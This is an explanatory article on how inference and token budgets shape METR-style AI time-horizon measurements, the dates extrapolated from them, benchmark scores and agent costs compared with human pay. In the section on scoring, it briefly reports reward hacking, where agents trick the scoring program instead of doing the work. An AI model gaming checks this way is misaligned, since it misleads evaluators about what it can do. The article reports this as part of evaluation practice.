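# How the inference budget affects AI time horizons and the dates extrapolated from them

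## How a time horizon is measured, and where the inference budget enters

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, normally 50%, where length is the time the task takes skilled people. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters have since extended that trend to predict when AI systems will be able to do work that takes a person a month or more.

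The hours in a time horizon describe how hard a task is, not how long the agent works or how much inference it uses. An agent with a two-hour horizon is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Because an agent with a larger inference budget will usually finish more tasks, a horizon belongs to a model at a particular budget, even though the familiar chart has one point per model.

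### Tokens, agents and scaffolds

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and developers charge for its use by the token. On its own, the model can only produce text, so engineers turn it into an agent by running it inside software called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model tools such as a command line, runs the commands it writes, adds the output to the transcript and prompts it for the next step. This repeats until the model submits an answer or the scaffold stops it. The model works from the transcript so far at each step, so a long task can use far more tokens than the final answer contains.

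Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. The inference budget is everything an agent may use while working on a task: tokens, time, retries after a failure, and parallel attempts.

The scaffold can matter as much as the model. In November 2025, METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, using METR's own scaffold, but less than one hour using Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programmers. The size of the gap is rough because METR could not run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks and suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different kind of work.

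### From timed people to a 50% point

METR starts with a set of tasks that a computer can score. Kwa and colleagues used 170. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Seven were eight-hour machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, and 66 were single steps of programming work that take seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a person one minute. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, after inferring the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulation thirtyfold with custom graphics-card code takes eight hours. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks for version 1.1 of the measurement, in January 2026, and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

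Next, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. For HCAST, METR also offered bonuses for success and speed. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where nobody succeeded under proper conditions, as with 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length.

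The people METR times are new to each task, so its task lengths reflect how long the work takes someone without prior context. On a small set of real issues in METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The choice of average matters less. Using an arithmetic mean would raise average task times by about 25%, according to METR's note on the measure's limitations (2026).

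METR now runs the agent six independent times on each task (the 2025 paper used about eight runs) and marks each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark is set at human performance. Reviewers also look for reward hacks, runs in which the agent tricks the scoring program instead of doing the work, and mark them as failures. This can change the measured horizon considerably. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have had a horizon of 3 hours 50 minutes if METR had counted the hacks as successes.

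Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve running from 1 down to 0 as tasks get longer:

P(success) = σ( β · (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are fitted for each model. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which gives a β close to 1 with natural logarithms. At β = 1 the formula simplifies to h / (h + t), so success falls gradually as tasks get longer than h. Such a model has a one-in-three chance of completing a task twice as long as its horizon, and a one-in-five chance if the task is four times as long.

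A 50% success rate can mean that the agent completes every task half the time or that it always completes half the tasks, but in practice it is a mixture of the two. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From a trend to a date

To get a trend, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and drew the best straight line through the points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time. Theirs was 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. Extrapolating then takes one line of arithmetic:

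months to target = doubling time × log2( target ÷ current horizon )

The usual target is a time horizon of one working month, which the paper puts at 167 hours. Reaching it from the 59-minute time horizon of early 2025 takes 7.4 doublings. At 212 days per doubling, the formula gives a date in the middle of 2029. The paper's own range was late 2028 to early 2031.

The date has moved a long way since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's figures for November 2026: public models reach up to 27 hours, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A working month is now log2(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings away, or about 9.5 months. Counting from the report's publication, that is early September 2027. (Strictly, the clock should start at the release of the model that reached 27 hours, since the trend is a line through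 release dates.)

The 27 hours, and any date calculated from the formula, apply only to tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also included work that calls for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

Even for that kind, measurements at the top of the range are uncertain. Few tasks are long enough to separate the best models from one another, and METR warned in May 2026 that anything above 16 hours was unreliable on the suite it was then using. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. Cotra, who works at METR, was writing about Claude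 Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is 13 months of progress at the current pace and more than the progress needed to go from 27 hours to a working month.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves, because errors in the task set tend to push every model's horizon the same way, and a factor common to all models doesn't change the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who failed, whom METR leaves out, raised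 horizons by 28 to 47%. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time, but the public data are not enough to test this.

The table below shows how errors of these sizes move the date extrapolated from the November figures. The second row uses the 2025 paper's seven-month doubling time, and the last two rows shift the starting point by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3.

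| Current horizon | Doubling time | Months until 167 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 hours | 3.6 months | 9.5 |
| 27 hours | 7 months | 18.4 |
| 62 hours | 3.6 months | 5.1 |
| 11.7 hours | 3.6 months | 13.8 |

The logarithm of human time may also not be the right scale for difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how human time converts into difficulty for an AI, rather than assuming the relationship is logarithmic. The resulting curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier doublings probably required less improvement in ability. The best models moved past the flat range in 2025, so a doubling time estimated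 from recent models should be less affected by it.

### Where the budget enters

None of the formulas above includes how much inference the agent used. But the fit depends entirely on which runs succeed and which fail, and that depends on when METR stops the agent. METR gives each run a token limit and a time limit, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens. Its public description of the method doesn't give a figure for either limit.

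METR allowed earlier agents 2 million tokens per attempt. Its staff had chosen that budget to be high enough not to limit performance, and those agents did seem to stop improving well before reaching it. In August 2025, METR's evaluators thought GPT-5 could have benefited from a larger budget. Three months later, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then.

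That sixteenfold increase overstates the change. METR reached GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through an interface that lacked a setting for requesting several candidate replies at once, so its scaffold used more tokens for every action. Part of the 32 million tokens went to this overhead. The model made use of a large budget, but METR describes the gains beyond 5 million tokens as modest. The limits have grown, but it is hard to tell from token counts how much more useful work they allow. METR warns against comparing absolute token use between models, because interfaces and scaffolds differ.

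To judge whether a limit was high enough, METR draws a capability curve, the model's measured performance plotted against its inference budget. For each number of tokens it recomputes the horizon, counting every run that had not finished by then as a failure. Where the curve has gone flat, the model has reached its plateau, and more budget would add almost nothing. METR concluded from the curves for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the models it compared that higher limits were unlikely to help them. (Some of the curves tick upward at the very end. The cause is a reminder to submit, which the model receives when its tokens are about to run out.)

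METR's horizons are thus best read as plateau figures. They are "unlimited" only in the sense that METR intends to set the token limit high enough that more tokens would no longer matter. A flat curve is good evidence that the limit is high enough, but only for one scaffold spending tokens in one way. The agent might achieve more with the same tokens if it spent them on parallel attempts, for example.

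In a July 2026 note, METR acknowledged that the time-horizon method "doesn't fully specify a budget" for tokens or for other resources, including computing power for experiments, calendar time and the number of times the agent may check its score. Nor does the method fully specify a budget for the people it compares with agents. In the same note, METR proposed a different measure, the expenditure horizon, which compares agents and people dollar for dollar.

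By METR's account, the gap matters little if the agent's performance levels off at a cost well below a person's, because any reasonable limit then gives about the same horizon. It becomes important if the agent is still improving when its cost approaches the person's pay, or if some other resource is the bottleneck. METR's note values skilled labor at $150 an hour, which makes a 27-hour task worth about $4,050. The budget is not a concern if an agent's performance on that task levels off at $50, but if it is still improving at $3,000, the horizon depends on where the evaluator stopped, and it is no longer clear that using the agent saves money.

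The error in the extrapolated date depends on whether the budget affects all models alike. If a tight limit halves every model's horizon, the trend line moves down but keeps its slope, and the date moves later by one doubling time, or 3.6 months at the current rate. If the limit hardly affects older models but substantially lowers the scores of newer ones, which attempt longer tasks, the estimated doubling time is too long, and the error in the date grows with the distance to the target horizon.

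### Three budget rules

An evaluator who wants to state the budget has to choose a rule for setting it. Three rules recur in the evidence, each suited to a different question.

- **Spend until the plateau.** How long a task can the model complete when cost is no object?
- **A fixed token limit.** How much longer a task can a newer model complete than an older one, when both get the same number of tokens?
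- **A fixed share of human cost.** How long a task can the model complete while costing no more than, say, a tenth of what a person would charge?

The affordable horizon is the longest task an agent completes at least half the time while staying under a chosen cost ratio. The cost ratio is the inference cost of completing a task divided by what a person would be paid for it. A ratio of 1, where the agent and the person cost the same, is called cost parity.

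A fixed token limit allows fewer tokens per hour of human work as tasks get longer. A limit of 2 million tokens gives an agent 2 million per human hour on a one-hour task, but only about 74,000 per hour on a 27-hour task. A budget set as a fixed share of human cost grows with the task. If human work costs $150 an hour and the agent may spend a tenth of the human cost, its budget is $15 for the one-hour task and $405 for the 27-hour one.

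A rising cost per task is therefore ambiguous evidence. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for it: models now complete larger tasks, which would also have cost more to give to a person, and models may be using more computation relative to the human cost of the same task. The first trend can continue indefinitely without making agents worse value, but the second would eventually make them too expensive to be useful, and a developer cannot spread that expense over many users as it can the cost of training.

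## How a token limit lowers the measured horizon

When an agent reaches its token limit, the scaffold stops it and the evaluator counts the run as a failure. In the data, this failure looks the same as a wrong answer from an agent with plenty of tokens left. Long tasks need more tokens than short ones, so a tight limit doesn't lower scores evenly. The extra failures fall mostly on the longest tasks, which are the ones that separate the best models from the rest.

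### How token use grows with task length

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how fast token use grows. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) uses 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. For each task, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, from any of 20 models on METR's tasks and 11 on its own, and plotted those tokens against the time a skilled person needs. The points roughly follow a power law:

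tokens = c × (human time)^k

The fitted exponent k is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if k = 1, and about 1.62 times as many if k = 0.7.

Redwood Research had predicted something close to this, a roughly linear relationship between time horizon and inference compute. An agent building software has to write at least a concise version of the code, however capable the model is. A math problem with a numerical answer could in principle take a single token, but Redwood still expected a roughly linear relationship. It allowed for an exponent slightly different from 1, since AI systems may be somewhat more or less cost-effective on long tasks than on short ones.

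The exponent is less certain than the general pattern. AISI notes large variation around the trend and has tested it only on cyber and software tasks. The selection of tasks and runs could also bias the exponent in either direction, so the true value could lie somewhat outside the fitted range. A task appears in the plot only if some agent solved it within the token limit, so the long tasks that need the most tokens are missing, which makes the exponent look too low. But short tasks have many successful runs and long tasks have few, so the run with the fewest tokens is more likely to be unusually low on a short task, which makes the exponent look too high.

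AISI also gives a rough scale, in which an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. This is hard to reconcile with the exponents. A 40-hour week is 40 times as long as an hour, so even with an exponent of 1 it needs only 40 times the tokens. For a week's work to use a billion tokens, an hour's work would have to use 25 million. The scale may describe typical runs rather than those that use the fewest tokens, and it is probably accurate only to about an order of magnitude.

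### Where a fixed limit cuts off

To see what a limit does, take an exponent of 0.85, the middle of AISI's range, and suppose that an hour-long task needs 1 million tokens. (The million is an illustrative figure, chosen for easy arithmetic.) Then:

tokens = 1,000,000 × hours^0.85

Solving for hours gives the longest task that fits within a limit:

hours = (limit ÷ 1,000,000)^(1 ÷ 0.85)

A model limited to 2.5 million tokens can't complete tasks longer than about 3 hours, and one limited to 50 million can't complete tasks longer than about 100 hours. A more capable model can't get past the cut-off unless it needs fewer tokens for the same task. The table gives the cut-off for several limits, including the 32 million tokens that METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

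| Token limit | Cut-off if k = 0.7 | Cut-off if k = 0.85 | Cut-off if k = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 million | 3.7 hours | 2.9 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 10 million | 27 hours | 15 hours | 10 hours |
| 32 million | 141 hours | 59 hours | 32 hours |
| 50 million | 267 hours | 100 hours | 50 hours |

On these assumptions, a task of one working month (167 hours) needs between 36 million and 167 million tokens. Under a 32-million-token limit, no agent could complete such a task, however good the models became, unless they also used fewer tokens.

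One of AISI's tasks suggests that the example is too generous. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. The formula gives 13 million tokens for a task of that length, but no model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million.

The cut-off affects the measured horizon through the logistic curve that the evaluator fits to the results. Suppose a model would have a horizon of 10 hours with ample tokens, and β = 1, so that it completes a share h / (h + t) of tasks of length t. It would complete 77% of three-hour tasks. Under the 2.5-million limit its success rate falls to zero just above that length, and the fitted horizon ends up somewhere around three hours. A model with a true horizon of 100 hours would complete 97% of three-hour tasks and also end up around three hours. The limit has hidden nearly all of a tenfold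 difference. A model with a one-hour horizon loses much less, because it would complete only a quarter of three-hour tasks and a ninth of eight-hour ones anyway. (Real runs vary a lot in how many tokens they use, so the actual cut-off is a gradual decline.)

AISI found that a token limit greatly lowered the measured horizon on its cyber tasks. Raising the limit twentyfold, from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, increased one recent model's 80% time horizon about sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

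The budget elasticity is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when the inference budget rises by 1%. Here it averages ln 6 ÷ ln 20, or about 0.6. On a plateau it is close to zero. If only the limit were holding the horizon down, the formula above would give an elasticity of 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.2. An elasticity of 0.6 suggests that both the limit and the model's ability were holding it down.

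This may overstate how much a tight limit lowers the measured horizon, because AISI, like METR, works out low-budget scores from runs with a larger budget. An agent told it has 50 million tokens may spend the first few million exploring. If it were told it had only 2.5 million, it might go straight for an answer and sometimes get it right. Running the agent again under each limit would settle this, but would cost more.

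### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

Cyber tasks could be a special case. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Their main experiment used three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026.

Each model attempted five benchmarks:

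- TerminalBench 2.0: 86 tasks on a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 software engineering problems from real code repositories
- FrontierMath: 12 expert-level mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 questions needing expert knowledge, with multiple-choice questions removed
- HealthBench: 100 of the hardest medical conversations in that benchmark, which a grader scores against physicians' criteria

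McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's results on two cyber benchmarks. Ten models had attempted a suite of 71 short tasks, and five had attempted The Last Ones, which was scored by the proportion of its 32 steps that a model completed. Counting these, the paper covers twelve models.

The main experiment used the same simple scaffold throughout, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. The limits for the cyber tasks were 50 million tokens for the short tasks and 100 million for The Last Ones. In the main experiment, each model made ten runs per task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, it received a message on how each answer had scored. The score counts the best answer, which makes the scores higher than they would be with a single submission.

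Large budgets also require a way to keep the transcript within the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can read at once. The smallest window among these models was 200,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used context compaction. When the transcript passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarized the earlier steps, and the scaffold replaced them with the summary.

An agent can use 10 million tokens while its transcript never exceeds 200,000, because the budget counts the whole transcript again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the transcript reaches 130,000 tokens after 65 steps, and the agent has used about 4.3 million. Without compaction, the agent would fill its context window a little later. Its capability curve would then flatten at several million tokens because the window was full, even if the model could have made good use of more. McFadyen and colleagues warn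 that caps on time or steps can produce false plateaus in the same way.

To decide whether a curve was still rising, they compared the score at the limit with the score at half the limit. They called growth weak if the difference equaled less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. The table shows the models' average gain between the budget other evaluators typically use and the largest budget tested. The "per tenfold" column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

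| Benchmark | Typical budget | Limit tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold | Models still improving at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | all 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | mixed |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | 1 of 6 without feedback, 2 with it |
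| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | none |
| Short cyber tasks | – | 50 million | – | – | all 10 |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | – | 3 of 5 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising the budget above typical levels would improve scores on the two software benchmarks only slightly. This seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but TerminalBench scores would probably have kept rising well beyond 10 million tokens. They rose by only 1.3 points between 7.3 and 10 million tokens, but that increase in budget is less than half a doubling, so the gain implies a curve almost as steep as the one for FrontierMath. The 7.3 million figure is itself an estimate, converted from a 3.3-hour limit that applies to the longest tasks.

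The starting point also explains why AISI reports much larger software gains. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The gain was about 22% on math and academic questions, although the budget for Humanity's Last Exam stopped at 5 million. Most of the software gain came before the upper end of the range of budgets evaluators typically use. But some evaluators stop early, since that range begins at about 0.9 million tokens for TerminalBench and 0.5 million for SWE-Bench Pro.

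HealthBench shows the clearest plateau. All six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, and allowing hundreds of times more made almost no difference. The models have no tools on this benchmark and can't check a medical answer by running it, so more tokens may not help if they don't already know the answer. McFadyen and colleagues also mention the grader and the scaffold as possible causes.

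A model's curve can flatten for different reasons. On The Last Ones, the curves flattened for both the oldest and newest models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 apparently could get no further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while the later ones generally kept improving. This is weak evidence by itself because it covers only 12 problems, but newer models also usually gained more from large budgets on the other benchmarks. A fixed limit therefore tends to lower the measured horizons of newer models more, which can also distort the doubling time.

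This would be less of a problem if newer models needed far fewer tokens for the same task, since that would lower c in the formula and move the cut-off to longer tasks. On four of the six benchmarks suitable for this analysis, newer models used fewer output tokens on the tasks they solved, but on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam the number didn't change significantly. The range of tasks models could solve at all improved on all six.

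Readers often can't tell whether a token limit affected a published score. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources reporting results on the five main benchmarks, including developers' own announcements, and 42 did not state a token limit.

### From 50 million tokens to a billion

AISI had reported the effect on cyber tasks in March 2026, working with Irregular, a security company that also evaluates AI models. Before then, extra budget had rarely changed results much, because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) compared older models with ones released in November 2025, allowing up to 50 million tokens per run in AISI's tests and 1,000 steps in Irregular's. Both groups improved with more budget, but the newer models improved more and could use 10 to 50 times the usual budget productively.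 About 8% of AISI's tasks had no successful run until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI's success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, which the power law could explain. With an exponent of 0.85, doubling the budget multiplies the length of the longest task that fits within it by 2^(1 ÷ 0.85), or about 2.3. If a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of human time, each doubling brings roughly the same number of new tasks within reach. The steady rise would then reflect the mix of tasks as well as the model, and it should stop when the benchmark runs out of longer tasks that the model can solve.

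Single runs were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run. Irregular's average cost per run was under $1 on easier tasks, up to $20 on medium and most hard tasks, and close to $100 on a few hard ones. Evaluations are expensive because they need many runs. At $10 per run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model, and testing several models or raising the limit tenfold multiplies that.

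Irregular suggests choosing a limit by looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the limit is very low, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. The limit with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants successes cheaply, but it will usually be too low for measuring what a model can do, since successes on the hardest tasks may come only at budgets where the average success costs more.

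AISI notes that the samples were large enough to show that budget matters but too small to give precise success rates, and that the comparison can't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. It also notes that METR's results suggest gains may not continue at high budgets for all software engineering.

The largest budgets so far, however, come from software. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. According to AISI, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. For four 40-hour weeks, the formula with c = 1 million would give only about 75 million tokens. Either long software projects need many more tokens per hour of human work than the example assumes, or this agent used tokens far less efficiently than the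 successful runs on which AISI based its fit, which were those that used the fewest tokens. Any evaluation with a limit in the tens of millions of tokens would have missed that progress.

### Whether the plateau is within reach

METR's practice of raising the token limit until the capability curve goes flat works only if the curve flattens at a budget the evaluator can afford. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026), Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's first reasoning models, argues that performance depends more and more on how much compute a model uses while working, because longer reasoning, scaffolds and groups of agents all raise scores. On this view, the curve often flattens only at budgets too large to test. A model then has a different score at each budget instead of one "unlimited" score, and reporting a single number hides trends that matter for safety. Brown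 wants evaluators to report performance as a curve against compute, and wants developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic high-budget use.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) makes the strongest claim that scores plateau as models use more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by the half-year of their release and averaged the top ten benchmark scores at each level of token use. The curves flattened in every period, although on most benchmarks the peak moved to larger token counts over time.

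More tokens have improved results only up to a limit, and that limit has been rising. But this is weak evidence about agents on long tasks, because the benchmarks are mostly sets of questions, such as GPQA in science and AIME in mathematics, and the curves combine results from different models. A model that uses unusually many tokens may be inefficient, which would flatten the curve even if each model would have done better with a larger budget.

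METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programmers, with 8 million tokens per run. The capability curve had not clearly flattened by that limit, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary horizon barely changed. A curve that is still rising at the limit is therefore a reason to test a larger budget, but it doesn't prove that the limit is too low.

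Changing the scaffold made little difference either. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of resampled comparisons.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens. METR also tried it with a simple scaffold that had automatic compaction, in case the context window was limiting the model. That scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's usual one, though METR had spent much less effort refining it.

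METR's flat curves and AISI's rising ones are more compatible than they appear. In the worked example, 5 million tokens are enough for tasks of about 6.6 hours, more than twice GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, so the model's ability should have become the main constraint at about that point. A token limit has little effect only if it allows tasks much longer than the model's horizon, so the limit has to rise as horizons grow. The same formula gives about 16 million tokens for a task at the 27-hour horizon of the best public models in November 2026, and about 54 million for a task four times as long, which a model with that horizon and β = 1 would complete one time in five. A limit of 32 million tokens, which was ample for a model with a horizon under three hours, would cut off some of those successes.

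## What agents cost compared with the people they would replace

Agents and people both cost more on longer tasks, so agents become worse value only if their costs rise faster than people's pay. Two analyses of METR's data disagree about whether this is happening. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, found moderate evidence that it is. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from powerful AI, concluded in March 2026 that it isn't. For GPT-5 on tasks of up to two hours, Ord's figures imply that the agent costs about as much as a person, while Redwood's imply that it costs about a hundredth as much.

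### Ord's hourly cost

Ord measures what an agent costs per hour of human work:

hourly cost = cost of completing a task at the 50% horizon ÷ length of the horizon in hours

If an agent with a two-hour horizon spends $20 on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $10, however long it runs. Dividing that by a person's hourly pay gives the cost ratio.

Suppose the best horizon triples every year. If the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. If it grows more slowly, agents get cheaper relative to people. If it grows faster, part of the progress on METR's chart comes from higher spending, and a model may be too expensive to use when it first reaches a given horizon.

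Ord had some reason to suspect the last of these. Over seven years, models grew about 4,000-fold in size, and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. If computation per token rises in proportion to size, computation per task grew about 400 million-fold, while horizons grew several thousand-fold, from a few seconds to a few hours. This doesn't settle the matter, because computation became cheaper over the same period, researchers found large efficiencies, and the tasks of 2019 cost almost nothing to begin with.

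This can't be worked out from METR's total spending either, because METR sometimes spends just enough to reach the plateau and sometimes many times more. Ord therefore used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5. It plots capability curves for several agents, with cost per task and time horizon on logarithmic axes, and includes a line for people.

On such a chart, all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, because doubling both the cost and the horizon leaves the hourly cost unchanged. For each agent, Ord drew the cheapest of these lines that still touches the agent's curve. The point where they touch is the agent's cheapest point, which Ord calls the "sweet spot". Its position follows from the budget elasticity e:

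hourly cost = budget ÷ horizon, so 1% more budget changes the hourly cost by about (1 − e)%

A larger budget lowers the hourly cost while e is above 1 and raises it once e falls below 1, so the cost is lowest where e equals 1.

The plateau has no such natural starting point. Ord places it where e has dropped to 0.1, so that 10% more budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%, and calls this the saturation point. The threshold is arbitrary, as Ord acknowledges, but it roughly matches where the curves look flat. (The average elasticity of 0.6 that AISI's cyber results imply is between the two points.)

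The table gives the main hourly costs that Ord read from the chart.

| Agent or person | Lower figure | Higher figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its cheapest point | $13 at the start of its plateau |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its cheapest point | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Person | $120 at best | about the same on longer tasks |

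Multiplying each hourly cost by the task length gives the budget per task. GPT-5 needed about $10 per task for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour one. The budget rose 24-fold while the horizon rose 2.7-fold, an elasticity of about 0.3. The o3 model needed $525 per task to reach its full horizon, and it would still fail half the tasks of that length. A person would do one for $180.

Agents on the chart with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at their cheapest points and at their saturation points. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that some are already close to what people cost. If so, unsustainable growth in inference spending is driving part of METR's trend, and practical use of agents will fall further behind it over time.

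Ord acknowledged several weaknesses in this evidence. The chart covers a small and possibly unrepresentative set of models, and the upticks at the end of some curves make it hard to tell where they flattened. Ord did not fit trend lines or plot hourly cost against release date. METR also appeared to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from the older o1's prices, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. On a later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars, OpenAI's models are closer to the others, which supports that suspicion. Models with longer horizons still tended to use more tokens. Ord told a reader that the data were enough to raise the question but not to answer it.

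The lack of release dates matters because the claim is that costs are rising over time, but the chart only compares models by horizon length. Grok 4 is newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has a longer horizon, yet both cost $0.40 an hour at their cheapest points. The high figures belong to o3 and GPT-5, whose prices are doubtful.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that every model in the analysis was state of the art at release, so the chart doesn't show how much cheaper the same capability becomes later.

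### Larger tasks or heavier spending

Redwood Research had already disputed Ord's argument in February 2026 by distinguishing between completing larger tasks and spending more relative to the cost of a human.

If a person costs $120 an hour and an agent completes a one-hour task for $4, the agent costs about 3% as much as the person. If the next model completes a ten-hour task for $40, the cost per task has risen tenfold but the ratio hasn't changed. If it needs $400 for that task instead, the ratio rises to 33%, and another tenfold rise would make the agent more than three times as expensive as the person.

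Redwood expected an agent's horizon to grow in proportion to its budget at first, and more slowly after that. Plotting the capability curve against the cost ratio instead of dollars turns the first stretch into a vertical line, because the horizon grows while the ratio stays the same. A new model that extends this line upward completes larger tasks at the same relative cost, while one that gains only at higher cost ratios depends on heavier spending.

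Redwood drew its charts with invented data, so they illustrate its argument but aren't evidence for it. It guessed that most progress in 2025 came from larger tasks. It made an exception for the advances behind gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, some of which probably used much more compute relative to human cost.

Heavier spending can still be worthwhile for a while. In domains where answers are easy to check, Redwood expected a long stretch of poor but useful returns, such as eight times the compute for twice the horizon. Each such doubling multiplies the ratio of agent cost to human cost by four. An agent that starts at 3% of human cost would reach 12% after one doubling, 48% after two, and 192% after three.

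### Redwood's cost ratio

In March, Redwood Research measured the ratio using METR's public data, which record how many tokens each run used and what a person would cost for each task. The price of tokens came from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many developers. Models have separate prices for input tokens, which they read, and output tokens, which they write. The data give only the total, so Redwood used the simple average of the two prices:

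cost ratio = tokens used × (input price + output price) ÷ 2 ÷ human cost of the task

For each model, Redwood took the median ratio of agent cost to human cost over successful runs on tasks about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. The ratio was roughly 3% for current frontier models, or $3.60 an hour if a person costs $120 an hour. It did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours across successive models.

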